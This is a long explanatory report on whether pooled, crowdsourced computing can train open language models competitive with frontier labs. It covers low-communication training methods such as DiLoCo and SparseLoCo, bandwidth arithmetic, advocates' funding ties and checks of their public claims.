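# Can crowdsourced computing keep open AI models competitive with frontier labs?

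## What is claimed, and what a reader needs to know to test it

Crowdsourced compute is computing power that many separate owners donate or sell to one AI project over the internet. Several companies and open-source communities claim that computers pooled in this way can train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, without a purpose-built datacenter. They also claim that the resulting models will be open to everyone and will keep pace with the best from the leading laboratories.

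Projects differ in the size of model they aim to train. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* announced a fairly small model in November 2024 and gave frontier sizes as the next goal. A frontier model is one of the most capable that exist at a given date. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is a community project's design for a far smaller model, which participants are to train on their own computers. The file available so far contains only the random numbers from which training will start.

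Five organisations recur in accounts of the subject. Prime Intellect began as a platform for pooling surplus computing power (Fortune, 2024) and now sells training tools and computing to more than 6,000 customers, according to its investor Intel Capital. Nous Research runs Psyche, a network that coordinates training through the Solana blockchain. Pluralis Research (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*) splits each model among participants so that none of them holds all of it. Covenant AI built the training network Templar on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency. It left Bittensor in April 2026 after a quarrel over who controls the blockchain (The Block, 2026, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*). Gensyn is building software to join laptops, gaming PCs and other scattered devices into one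 training network.

Crowdsourced computing is older than language models. Starting in 1999, SETI@home sent radio-telescope recordings to home computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and over five million people took part, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, was faster than the world's largest supercomputer during the Covid pandemic. Between 2017 and 2021, volunteers' computers played more than ten million games of Go to train the program Leela Zero. Collaboratively trained language models followed, including sahajBERT, a small model for Bengali. In the science projects and Leela Zero's games, each computer could work alone on its own piece and send back the result, but training a language model is harder to split into independent pieces.

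### Why training normally happens in one building

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with random parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the function, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and combines the errors into one number, the loss. It then works backwards through the function to calculate the gradient, a list that shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. An update rule, called the optimizer, uses the gradient to adjust every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This completes one training step, and the process repeats with the next batch. *How far can decentralized training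 over the internet scale?* (2025), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was trained in about 235,000 steps.

No single chip has enough memory to train a large model. Training runs on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once. The Nvidia H100, a common datacenter GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-4 took up more than 10 terabytes during training, according to Gensyn.

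Engineers therefore divide the job. In data parallelism, every node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds the whole model and works on different text. At the end of each step, the nodes average their gradients so that they all make the same update and their models stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers, the successive stages of the function. It passes its intermediate results to the next node and later receives gradients back. Large runs combine these methods with finer divisions. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s with four kinds of parallelism (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

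The GPUs are kept in one building because they constantly exchange data. The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so in data parallelism each message is about as large as the model itself. Gensyn gives the example of a small model with one billion parameters at two bytes each. Every GPU has to share 2 gigabytes at every step, which takes at least 16 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, while a whole step in a datacenter can take less than one second. Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, plain data parallelism would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Pluralis's founder, Long (2024), compares roughly 200 megabits per second over the internet with 500 gigabits per second inside a datacenter, a factor of 2,500.

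The other difficulty is that no node can start the next training step until all have finished the current one, so one slow or broken GPU holds up the rest. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. A single operator controlled that hardware, whereas volunteers can switch off their machines whenever they like.

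Training over the internet gets round the slow links by communicating less often and sending less each time. In the data-parallel version, a node takes some number H of steps on its own and then sends out its pseudo-gradient, the total change it has made to the model since the last synchronisation. If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round and θᵣ for the parameters of node r after its H steps, then

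Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

θ(new) = θ − α × (average of Δᵣ over all nodes)

where α sets how far the group moves. With α = 1 and nothing lost on the way, the new model is simply the average of the nodes' separate models.

Compression reduces communication further. In *Covenant-72B*, Covenant AI's researchers, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), used H = 30 for a model of 72 billion parameters and had each node send only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. Each block of 4,096 values therefore took 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would need in full at ordinary 32-bit precision. Each node kept a running record of what it had left out and added most of it to later messages.

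Pipeline parallelism needs a different solution because machines must send each other the intermediate results between layers for every small batch. Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold. Its method lets a gaming PC join a run even when the whole model is too large for its memory, which plain data parallelism does not allow.

All these savings may reduce the model's quality. The longer nodes work alone, the further their copies of the model drift apart, and a compressed message only approximates the original. Experiments are needed to measure any loss in quality.

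### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the main stage of training a standard rule of thumb gives

C = 6ND

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 follows from the procedure above. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and the backward pass that yields the gradient costs about twice as much, so the total is 2 + 4 operations per parameter per token. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token; for those, N counts the parameters in use.

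Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that in a real run. At that rate, one H100 would need nearly five years, and a hundred working in parallel with no loss of efficiency would need about two and a half weeks.

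Training compute only loosely predicts a model's quality, because cleaner data or a better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. A fair test of training over the internet has to keep the compute, data and model design the same and change only the network.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning comes next. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as additional training for particular tasks, using worked examples or reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a mathematics problem, and each attempt receives a score. A common method compares the rollouts for the same problem and adjusts the model's parameters to make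 the better ones more likely. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on RL to teach models to reason at length.

RL puts a lighter load on the network than pretraining does. A machine that only generates rollouts needs a fairly recent copy of the model and sends back text, not gradients. Epoch AI describes systems in which this copy often lags two to five updates behind. A crowd might therefore do well at RL and badly at pretraining, but it would need a pretrained model to start from. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, an RL run that spread rollout generation over many nodes, started from QwQ-32B, a model trained by the Chinese company Alibaba.

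### What "open" can mean

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and adapt. An open-source model, in the strict sense borrowed from software, also includes the training code and enough information about the data for an outsider to study, change and rebuild the model. Companies often use "open source" for models that have only open weights. Pluralis has objected that outsiders can't see the data behind Meta's Llama models or help develop the next one.

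Letting people take part in training a model is a separate kind of openness from releasing its weights. When the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched a joint training effort, it wrote that "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory" (*Project Tapestry*, 2026). Training runs also differ in who may join. A whitelisted run admits only those the organiser has approved, while a permissionless run admits anyone who meets its published technical requirements.

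Those requirements can be hard to meet. Covenant AI let anyone join its run without approval and released the model under the permissive Apache licence. But Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, datacenter GPUs a generation newer than the H100, and few people have that hardware at home.

Open participation can also exist without open weights. In Avraham and colleagues' scheme, no participant ever holds the complete model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train and run a model collectively while preventing anyone from extracting it. The motive is economic, since the model's value stays with its contributors if nobody can take the weights. If such a scheme succeeded, it would let more people take part in building AI but would not add to the models that anyone can download.

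### Five claims in one

The two sentences at the start bundle together five claims, each of which could be true while another is false.

1. Training over the internet works at all. One finished run is enough to show this for models of that size.
2. It costs little in quality at equal training compute. This takes matched experiments in which only the network differs.
3. Enough compute can be gathered. The evidence here is the capacity of existing networks and their growth, set against what frontier models use.
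4. The compute comes from a crowd and not from rented datacenter servers. Only participation records can settle this: how many owners there were, what hardware they brought and who paid for it.
5. The resulting models match the frontier. The comparison has to be with the best models of the same date, since the frontier keeps moving.

Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another. Prime Intellect presented the completion of INTELLECT-1 as proof that large-scale training is "no longer confined to large corporations". The completed run shows that the method works, but whether it reduced large corporations' control over training depends on where the machines came from. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, the only way to contribute at launch was to use Prime Intellect's own platform to rent H100s that the company had selected. Contributions from people's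 own hardware were planned for later.

A count of nodes cannot show whether a run used a crowd or a rented cluster, because the two can overlap. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists consumer GPUs at home, machines from the major cloud providers, and small operators on GPU marketplaces as contributors to the same runs. A person who rents a cloud server for a week and connects it to a shared project is an independent participant, but the computing power comes from a datacenter.

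Claims about quality can be misread in a similar way. Lidin and colleagues describe their model as broadly competitive with centrally trained models of about its size, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. The comparison gives only a rough indication of how training over the internet affects quality because, as the researchers acknowledge, the models also differed in their data and training recipes. It provides no evidence about whether the model could match the frontier models of March 2026, when the paper appeared.

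Whether pooled training can work at frontier scale is also a separate question from whether it will reach that scale. Epoch AI judges that it is probably feasible as engineering, but thinks its developers are unlikely to assemble a frontier amount of compute this decade. Quoting only the first judgement can make it sound like support for the whole claim.

One claim can also fail without disproving the others. The AI Alliance wants cloud companies, national computing centres and universities to train a model together while each keeps control of its own data. If such a consortium came near the frontier, it would do a great deal to keep open models competitive, even though it would not use crowdsourced computing.

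## The arguments for and against, and who makes them

Most of the public case for crowdsourced training comes from people who build or invest in it. When Prime Intellect's founders launched the company in April 2024, they promised that "anyone will be able to contribute compute, capital and code". Prime Intellect (2024) planned to gather compute from many suppliers, write software to train across them, train open models, and eventually let contributors own those models together. *INTELLECT–1*, the company's announcement of its first large run that October, described open-source AI as "the key to countering the risks of centralization". The run finished in November, and Prime Intellect wrote that it had laid a foundation that could "rival centralized training facilities".

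Nous Research made a similar case for Psyche in 2025. Its *Democratizing AI* argued that only large corporations can afford to train advanced models, which leaves them to decide what values the models follow, while "enormous amounts of computing power sit idle or underutilized worldwide". Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto company, surveyed the field that year and found that other projects also wanted to use spare GPUs and reduce a few labs' control over AI. It added that the crypto industry has its own motive, because it wants an AI industry that runs on blockchains from end to end.

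The advocates also have financial ties to one another. CoinFund, a crypto investment firm, backs Prime Intellect, Gensyn and Pluralis. Individual investors in Prime Intellect's first $5.5 million round included Gensyn's Ben Fielding and a member of Nous Research. According to Fortune (2025), the crypto investor Paradigm supplied almost all of a $50 million round for Nous, at a $1 billion valuation based on a cryptocurrency token rather than shares. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI startup Pluralis raises $7.6 million in funding* (2025) reported that investors in Pluralis received warrants for a cryptocurrency in case the company ever issues one. Some of these backers could profit from wider belief in the technology long before any pooled model reached the frontier.

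### The argument in outline

Put together, the advocates' statements make roughly this argument:

1. Computers outside the leading labs hold far more computing power than any one company can assemble, and much of it is idle.
2. Compression and less frequent synchronisation let those computers train one model over the internet.
3. Payment will persuade enough of their owners to join.
4. A model's quality depends mainly on the computing power that goes into it.

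Therefore, a pooled network can train models as good as any company's, and perhaps better ones.

Long made the boldest claim, arguing in 2024 that pooled training might produce the best models of all because it could assemble "several orders of magnitude" more computing power than a central operator. Jake Brukhman, CoinFund's founder and chief executive, has since argued that pooled runs are growing faster than centralised ones, and that earlier incumbents, such as IBM with its mainframes, lost to distributed rivals.

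The premises have to hold for the same machines at the same scale. An idle laptop counts toward the total in the first premise only if the methods in the second can use it. Compression that works for a small model on a hundred GPUs may not work for a frontier model on a hundred thousand.

### Objections, and the best replies to them

Long's essay answers four objections, which he calls myths, after stating the best case for each. The first is that internet connections are too slow. He replies that researchers had already trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters over links of 200 megabits per second at about half the normal speed, and that pipeline parallelism becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the number of values a layer handles per token doubles the data a node must pass on but quadruples the arithmetic inside the layer, so the node spends a smaller share of its time waiting for the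 network.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was much less hopeful. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he judged it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, because each extra connection on the route adds a delay and larger models have more data to move. The article described linking several small datacenters as more feasible and cited a 10-billion-parameter model trained with such methods. In a December 2025 Epoch AI review of newer compression methods, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's chief executive, concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to limit the size of pooled runs soon. The technical objection now has less support, at least among people who follow the research closely.

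Another objection is that household devices have too little memory. Long points out that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. He adds that an Apple M3 Max laptop chip can have 128 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100, though by his figures the H100 reads its memory about eight times faster. Training also needs memory for gradients and optimizer state, which can take several times as much as the layer itself. Wider layers ease the load on the network but need more memory, since doubling the width d roughly quadruples a layer's size. Engineers can split a layer between devices, but then the devices must communicate more.

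On cost, Long argues that scattered machines avoid the cooling bills that make up about 40 per cent of a datacenter's operating expenses, and that they can use cheap surplus electricity. Nous Research promises training "at a fraction of the cost of centralized approaches" but gives no price comparison. It expects GPU owners to join when their GPUs would otherwise be idle and to leave when a better-paid job comes along. This might keep prices low, but the network would lose machines when demand for GPUs was highest.

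Datacenters have been more efficient in measurements so far. In Pluralis's 2026 run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues got 63 per cent as many tokens from each unit of rated computing power as a centralised H100 cluster would give. Such a network needs about 1.6 times the rated computing power to match the cluster's speed, though it can still be cheaper if its GPUs and electricity cost much less. Long's main reply is that price hardly matters, because the best model will win most of the market and earn back whatever it cost to train. This argument holds only if the pooled network produces the best model, which is the point in dispute.

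The hardest objection to answer is that volunteer computing is too small. Long concedes that the H100s Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone had about a hundred times the peak capacity of volunteer computing. Gensyn also concedes that the cluster that trained GPT-4 had nearly three times the computing power of Folding@home at its height. It explains that volunteer projects stay small because the volunteers bear all the costs.

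Both companies respond by pointing to cryptocurrency. Bitcoin pays people to run computers, and in 2022 its network drew about 17 gigawatts on average, by Long's figures, against 240 megawatts for Meta's new chips. This is good evidence that payment can mobilise enormous amounts of hardware, but weaker evidence about training. Bitcoin's computers search for numbers independently of one another and do no floating-point arithmetic, as Long notes. They are also not mostly household machines. Epoch AI valued the network using the construction costs of IREN, which builds mining sites by the megawatt.

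Epoch doubts whether developers can gather a frontier amount of compute this decade, for reasons other than slow connections. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own datacenters that could supply a frontier run, even one divided among many sites. They were discussing whether regulators could track such runs, but their point also bears on the first premise, because much of the computing power that one lab does not own belongs to other very large companies, which have their own uses for it.

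The best reply is that a network can start small. Long expects small groups of machines to produce useful specialised models, such as image generators for one field or speech recognisers adapted to a new task, and to attract more contributors with each success. This gives people a reason to take part before a frontier run is possible, but such models may not bring in enough money or hardware for that run.

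Strangers who contribute computers might also send false results, either to sabotage a model or to collect payment without doing the work. Nous Research acknowledges that it has only a theoretical model for catching this and that a practical version "is still an open problem". Two GPUs can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so requiring exact matches would expel honest participants, while allowing small differences would let an attacker change the model slightly at every step.

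Pluralis deals with this through a program called the Authorizer, which checks each machine's hardware and software, assigns it a part of the model, and can shut it out by refusing to renew its credentials. This is workable, but it lets the company that operates the Authorizer decide who may train.

### Jack Clark, whom both sides quote

Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, co-founded Anthropic, one of the frontier labs that pooled training is supposed to challenge. In 2024, Prime Intellect cited his observation that nobody had efficiently trained a 10-billion-parameter model across the world, and presented INTELLECT-1 as the first run to do so. After it succeeded, Clark forecast a run of 30 billion parameters by April 2025. That month, in *Import AI 409*, he counted INTELLECT-2 as fulfilling the forecast, although that run was reinforcement learning, not pretraining. He then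 forecast a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. This also came true, as Covenant AI was training its 72-billion-parameter model by the end of the year.

Clark took the political consequences seriously. Much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can assemble enough computing power to train powerful systems. He wrote that if pooled models proved good and made money, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" might become a new kind of competitor. That description would include a federation of universities or small cloud companies that used no home computers.

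Clark's two comments in 2026 are more cautious. In January, according to the crypto news site Coinlive, he passed on Epoch AI's estimate that pooled runs were growing much faster than frontier runs but were still about a thousand times smaller. In March, in *ImportAI 449*, he called the finished Covenant model "a long way from the frontier". He said it was trained on about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model. He could imagine pooled training supplying many of the models that run on people's own devices, while proprietary models trained on far more compute dominated the cloud.

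Supporters overstated the significance of the January comment. TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* (2026), written for followers of the Bittensor blockchain, treated it as recognition from an insider at a leading lab. But the largest active network of its kind can still be tiny beside a frontier datacenter. Global Advisors' *Jack Clark on Exponential Growth in Decentralized AI Training* (2026) wrongly credits Clark with Epoch AI's sentence about 600,000-fold growth since 2020, so a reader who sees the sentence in both places might mistake one estimate for two.

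Clark has an obvious interest in the outcome, but his judgement of the Covenant model rests on a count of chips that anyone can check. In 2024, The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* predicted, without any test results, that INTELLECT-1 would fall short even of some smaller open models. Epoch AI later rated INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters. Epoch still considered the quality loss from pooled training modest, because the two models had used similar amounts of training compute.

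### Checking Brukhman's article

Brukhman made the advocates' most confident recent case in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 27 July 2026). He wrote that independent contributors were training "frontier-scale models" and that every major objection to the method had fallen. A note under the article discloses that CoinFund invests in companies that build decentralised AI infrastructure, but doesn't name them. One is Pluralis, whose run is Brukhman's first example. Brukhman himself had announced that investment, with Braathen and Sharma, in *Our Investment in Pluralis*. In the 2024 essay, Long thanked Brukhman's online account for comments on a draft.

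Brukhman says that Pluralis trained its model across "thousands" of GPUs. Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor nodes over the whole 40 days, and the company admitted only about 60 at a time. Pluralis ran another 44 nodes itself once the run was open to the public, so roughly a hundred machines were running at any moment. Another 745 programs supplied them with text but needed no GPU. The run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1 used in 2024, so it does not settle the objection about scale.

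He also says the Pluralis and Covenant runs both took place "entirely outside a corporate data center". For the Covenant run this is very hard to believe, because each participant needed eight datacenter GPUs. The Pluralis run is a better example, since the company turned away most datacenter cards to show that it could manage without them. But it allowed the L40S, a datacenter card that 22 per cent of the nodes used. Half of all nodes also had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming PC has, and Pluralis accepts machines from cloud providers. Brukhman could fairly have said that no single datacenter trained either model.

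Brukhman takes his growth figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the largest pooled runs grow about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. He writes that the gap is closing at "roughly four times the rate" at which datacenters are scaling, but Epoch compared training runs, not datacenters. The four is 20 divided by 5, so the thousandfold gap would shrink to a quarter of its size each year. Even if both trends continued, it would not close until 2031, and Epoch doubts that pooled runs can keep growing so fast for that long. Brukhman omits Epoch's conclusion that pooled runs will not catch up this decade and writes that the only remaining question is when they will.

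He says that pooled training has proved cheaper per run than training in a datacenter, but gives no figures. The Pluralis result of 63 per cent efficiency is compatible with this claim but makes it harder to accept without figures.

He then mentions that Google DeepMind is developing decentralised methods of its own. It is, and its researchers invented DiLoCo, which Prime Intellect adapted for INTELLECT-1. But better ways to train over slow links also help the incumbents, who have faster links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two uses of these methods: a giant cloud company can spread one run over several of its own sites, or a community can train a model over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines the corporate version, with a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel, a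 semiconductor analyst and an investor in Prime Intellect, has said that Microsoft signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its datacenters.

Brukhman also expects, more modestly, that biologists and materials scientists will want models trained for their own fields, which need expertise and data more than a giant cluster. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that crowdsourced computing would match frontier labs, or that the scientists would need it, since a university could train such a model on a few rented servers.

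### Mainframes and personal computers

Brukhman compares the leading labs to IBM, which once believed that serious computing belonged in a central mainframe. Personal computers looked marginal at first but eventually proved IBM wrong. He also cites the internet and open-source software as cases in which a distributed challenger won.

The comparison weakens the common assumption that whoever owns the largest machines today must always lead, but it has a serious flaw as an argument for pooled training. Personal computers succeeded because they were useful on their own. An accountant could run a spreadsheet without waiting for ten thousand other machines to finish the same step. The nearest equivalent in AI is a laptop that runs an open-weight model, which Brukhman notes some Apple laptops can now do. Somebody still has to train that model first, and a datacenter can do it. Personal computers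 also did not end central computing, since companies later moved much of their work to cloud datacenters.

Open-source software also differs because a programmer's contribution can be copied to every user at almost no cost, whereas an hour of GPU time can be used in only one training run. The internet is his strongest example, because it joined separately owned networks into one system that worked better than its parts. But many of those networks belonged to universities, governments and telephone companies. If AI followed that pattern, the result would look more like Clark's federations than a crowd of gaming PCs.

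Volunteer computing is a closer precedent than any of these, and its record is mixed. SETI@home and Folding@home were each faster than the largest supercomputer of their day, which shows that a crowd can briefly beat a central machine at work that is easy to divide. SETI@home stopped in March 2020, and institutions went on building supercomputers. An advocate can reply that those projects never paid their participants. Whether payment would make enough of a difference depends on money and hardware, and cannot be settled by historical comparison.

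### How much weight the statements can bear

Announcements by Prime Intellect, Nous and Pluralis are good evidence of what the companies set out to do, and outsiders can hold the companies to the promises in them. They are also informative when they go against the speaker's interest. Nous gained nothing by admitting that it could not yet verify strangers' work, and Pluralis's researchers published the numbers that correct their investor's article. Clark's praise for a rival method deserves some extra weight for the same reason.

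A claim can be right or wrong whether or not the person making it has a financial stake. Erdil had no evident stake when he called the internet too slow for frontier training, and later research has made that judgement look too strong. Sevilla, who reached a different view, thanked engineers from both camps for their comments, including Arthur Douillard of Google DeepMind and Sami Jaghouar of Prime Intellect. He shows the arithmetic behind his estimate, so readers can check it.

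Confident forecasts from interested parties are worth much less, especially when they have no date. Clark's predictions included a size and a month, so they could be checked. Brukhman's claim that the gap will close at some point can't be disproved, however long the gap stays open.

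## Controlled experiments on the cost of training over slow connections

Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years for training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps. The model has 671 billion parameters, so a gradient at 32 bits per parameter is about 21 trillion bits. At every step a node must send that much and receive the same amount, which takes about 8 days in total at 60 megabits per second. Training takes about 235,000 steps. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes over such a connection has about 600 million parameters.

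The nodes would have to exchange about 18,000 times less data to cut the wait to 100 days. Some existing methods come close to that reduction, and matched experiments measure how much each one lowers model quality.

### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which dates from 2023, adds momentum to the basic scheme of H local steps followed by an average of the pseudo-gradients. Momentum is a running total of earlier updates that keeps the model moving in directions on which successive rounds agree. If Δ is the average pseudo-gradient and m the momentum, then

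m(new) = βm + Δ

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ + β × m(new))

where β, usually 0.9, sets how slowly old updates fade. Momentum matters a good deal. When Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a model of 512 million parameters without it, the final loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87.

Because the nodes communicate only once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. In the DiLoCo experiments, H went as high as 500 with only a small loss in quality, according to Epoch AI. A 500-fold reduction would cut the 5,000 years to ten.

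In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a Google study, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth that DiLoCo would need for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With 300 steps between synchronisations, a node would need 1.7 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing, and 13.3 gigabits per second to reach 90 per cent. A datacenter could easily supply the lower figure, but it is 28 times a typical home upload speed.

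A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, synchronises one part of the model at a time and lets the nodes keep training while the data travels. According to Epoch AI, this and the use of 4-bit numbers together reduce the demand on the network about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism. Streaming alone spreads the data transfer over time without reducing the total amount sent. When Sarfi and colleagues added streaming to their method for a 1-billion-parameter model, the largest message shrank from 35 to 12 megabytes and the final loss stayed at 2.51.

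### Sending only the largest changes

Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, keeps DiLoCo's local steps and also shrinks each message. Each node r computes

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ(new) = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

Here Δᵣ is the node's own pseudo-gradient and sᵣ is the message it sends. The nodes average these messages instead of full pseudo-gradients, and use no separate momentum. Top-k keeps the k values largest in magnitude in each block of 4,096 and sets the rest to zero. The quantiser, Q, sorts the surviving values into four groups and replaces each value with its group's average, so 2 bits are enough to identify the group. The error feedback, eᵣ, is a record of the changes the node has not yet sent.

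Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round, but the node sends only values above 1. With β at 0.95, the record grows from 0.3 to 0.59, then 0.86, then 1.11, and the node sends the change in the fourth round. Small but steady changes are therefore sent eventually, while random ones tend to cancel out.

Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter run compressed its messages 146-fold in this way. Most of each message recorded the positions of the values, using 12 bits per value. The theoretical minimum is 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to it slowed the system down. Sarfi and colleagues have since reported an encoding that comes within about 7 per cent of the minimum with negligible delay, which would raise the compression to roughly 200-fold.

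The run's nodes also took 30 local steps between exchanges, so in total they sent about 1/4,400 as much data as they would have by sharing full gradients at every step. The same settings would cut the upload time for the 671-billion-parameter model to about seven months at 60 megabits per second. Each node would also have to download the other nodes' updates and hold a model far too large for any home computer.

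### How much bandwidth the 72-billion-parameter run needed

Each update contains 64 of every 4,096 values at 14 bits each, an average of 0.22 bits per parameter. For 72 billion parameters, that is 15.75 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes. Up to 20 peers contributed to each round, and each uploaded its own update and downloaded everyone else's. With 20 peers, each downloaded 19 updates, or about 37 gigabytes.

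Lidin and colleagues report that the whole communication phase took 70 seconds on average. Downloading 37 gigabytes in that time requires about 4.3 gigabits per second, but they also report that each node was limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, the downloads would take ten minutes, and the upload alone would take 143 seconds, twice the reported total.

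The limits may apply to each GPU. Every peer had at least eight GPUs, which would allow downloads at 4 gigabits per second and cut the time to 75 seconds, close to the reported figure. A smaller test, of an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 peers, shows a similar mismatch. If it used the same compression, each peer's downloads would take 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second, but the reported communication time was 12 seconds. But Sarfi and colleagues, who describe the same measurements, write only that a "test node" stayed below the limits. Neither paper ties the limits to individual GPUs, so it is unclear what they apply to.

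The difference affects who could take part, because many homes can get a connection of 500 megabits per second but few have 4 gigabits. If the lower limit applied to a whole peer, the GPUs would have been idle for more than a third of the time, rather than the roughly 5 per cent the researchers report.

The amount each peer downloads also grows with the number of peers. With 1,000 peers, each would have to download about 2 terabytes per round. A larger network would need to combine the updates before they reach each peer, for instance by adding up values that belong to the same parameter. Sarfi and colleagues suggest this but did not use it in their main comparison.

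### Splitting the model between machines

In pipeline parallelism, the heavy traffic is the intermediate results that each group of layers, or stage, passes to the next. Avraham and colleagues report that in Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model, the results for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 values per token at 32 bits each, come to 671 megabits. Sending them takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second, while a typical contributor's GPU needed less than a third of a second to process the sequence.

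Pluralis's remedy, subspace networks, relies on the way a language model's layers work. Each layer adds its output to a running list of d values per token. Pluralis designs the model so that everything the layers add is a combination of the same k fixed directions. In matrix terms, each layer's output matrix W takes the form

W = ZUᵀ

where U is a fixed d × k matrix that all machines share, and training changes only Z. A machine can then subtract a part of the list that both sides already know and send the remaining values X as the k numbers XU. The receiver multiplies these by Uᵀ to recover X exactly. With d at 5,120 and k at about 51, the message shrinks 100-fold and the transfer time falls to about 0.03 seconds.

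The compression loses no information in transit, but it limits what the model can learn. In a smaller test, the constrained version had 0.94 billion trainable parameters, compared with 1.4 billion for an ordinary model of the same shape. Its loss matched that of a centralised reference over about 10,000 steps, a tenth of the full schedule. The reference for the 8.6-billion-parameter run had the same constraint, so that comparison measures the effect of using unreliable, scattered machines but excludes any effect of the compression itself.

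Long's point that wider layers ease the load on the network also applies to stages with more layers. If GPU speed stays the same, the bandwidth a stage needs per unit of arithmetic is proportional to 1/(L × d), where L is the number of layers and d is their width. Compression may also improve with model size. Pluralis used 40 directions at a width of 2,048 and about 51 at a width of 5,120, so compression rose from 51-fold to 100-fold. Avraham and colleagues decline to infer a general law from these two models.

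Memory limits the benefit because each gaming PC can hold only a certain number of layers. A larger model therefore needs more stages, and each extra stage adds a delay while data crosses the internet. Copies of the same stage also have to be kept in sync. Pluralis averages 5 per cent of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) instead applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage.

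### What the savings cost in quality

The Google study is the most systematic test of DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes. They tuned both methods at every size, and the DiLoCo runs synchronised every 30 steps. All runs of a given size used the same number of tokens, so adding nodes divided the same total work among more machines.

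With eight nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two nodes, DiLoCo's loss at 2.4 billion parameters was slightly lower than ordinary training's. By the study's formula for ordinary training, offsetting a 1 per cent increase in loss takes about 23 per cent more compute, so the 1.1 per cent increase was equivalent to needing about 1.25 times the compute.

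Epoch AI draws a higher figure from the same study, 1.5 times the compute for going from one node to eight, and extends it to 6 times for 10,000 nodes. The figure of 6 follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute by 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

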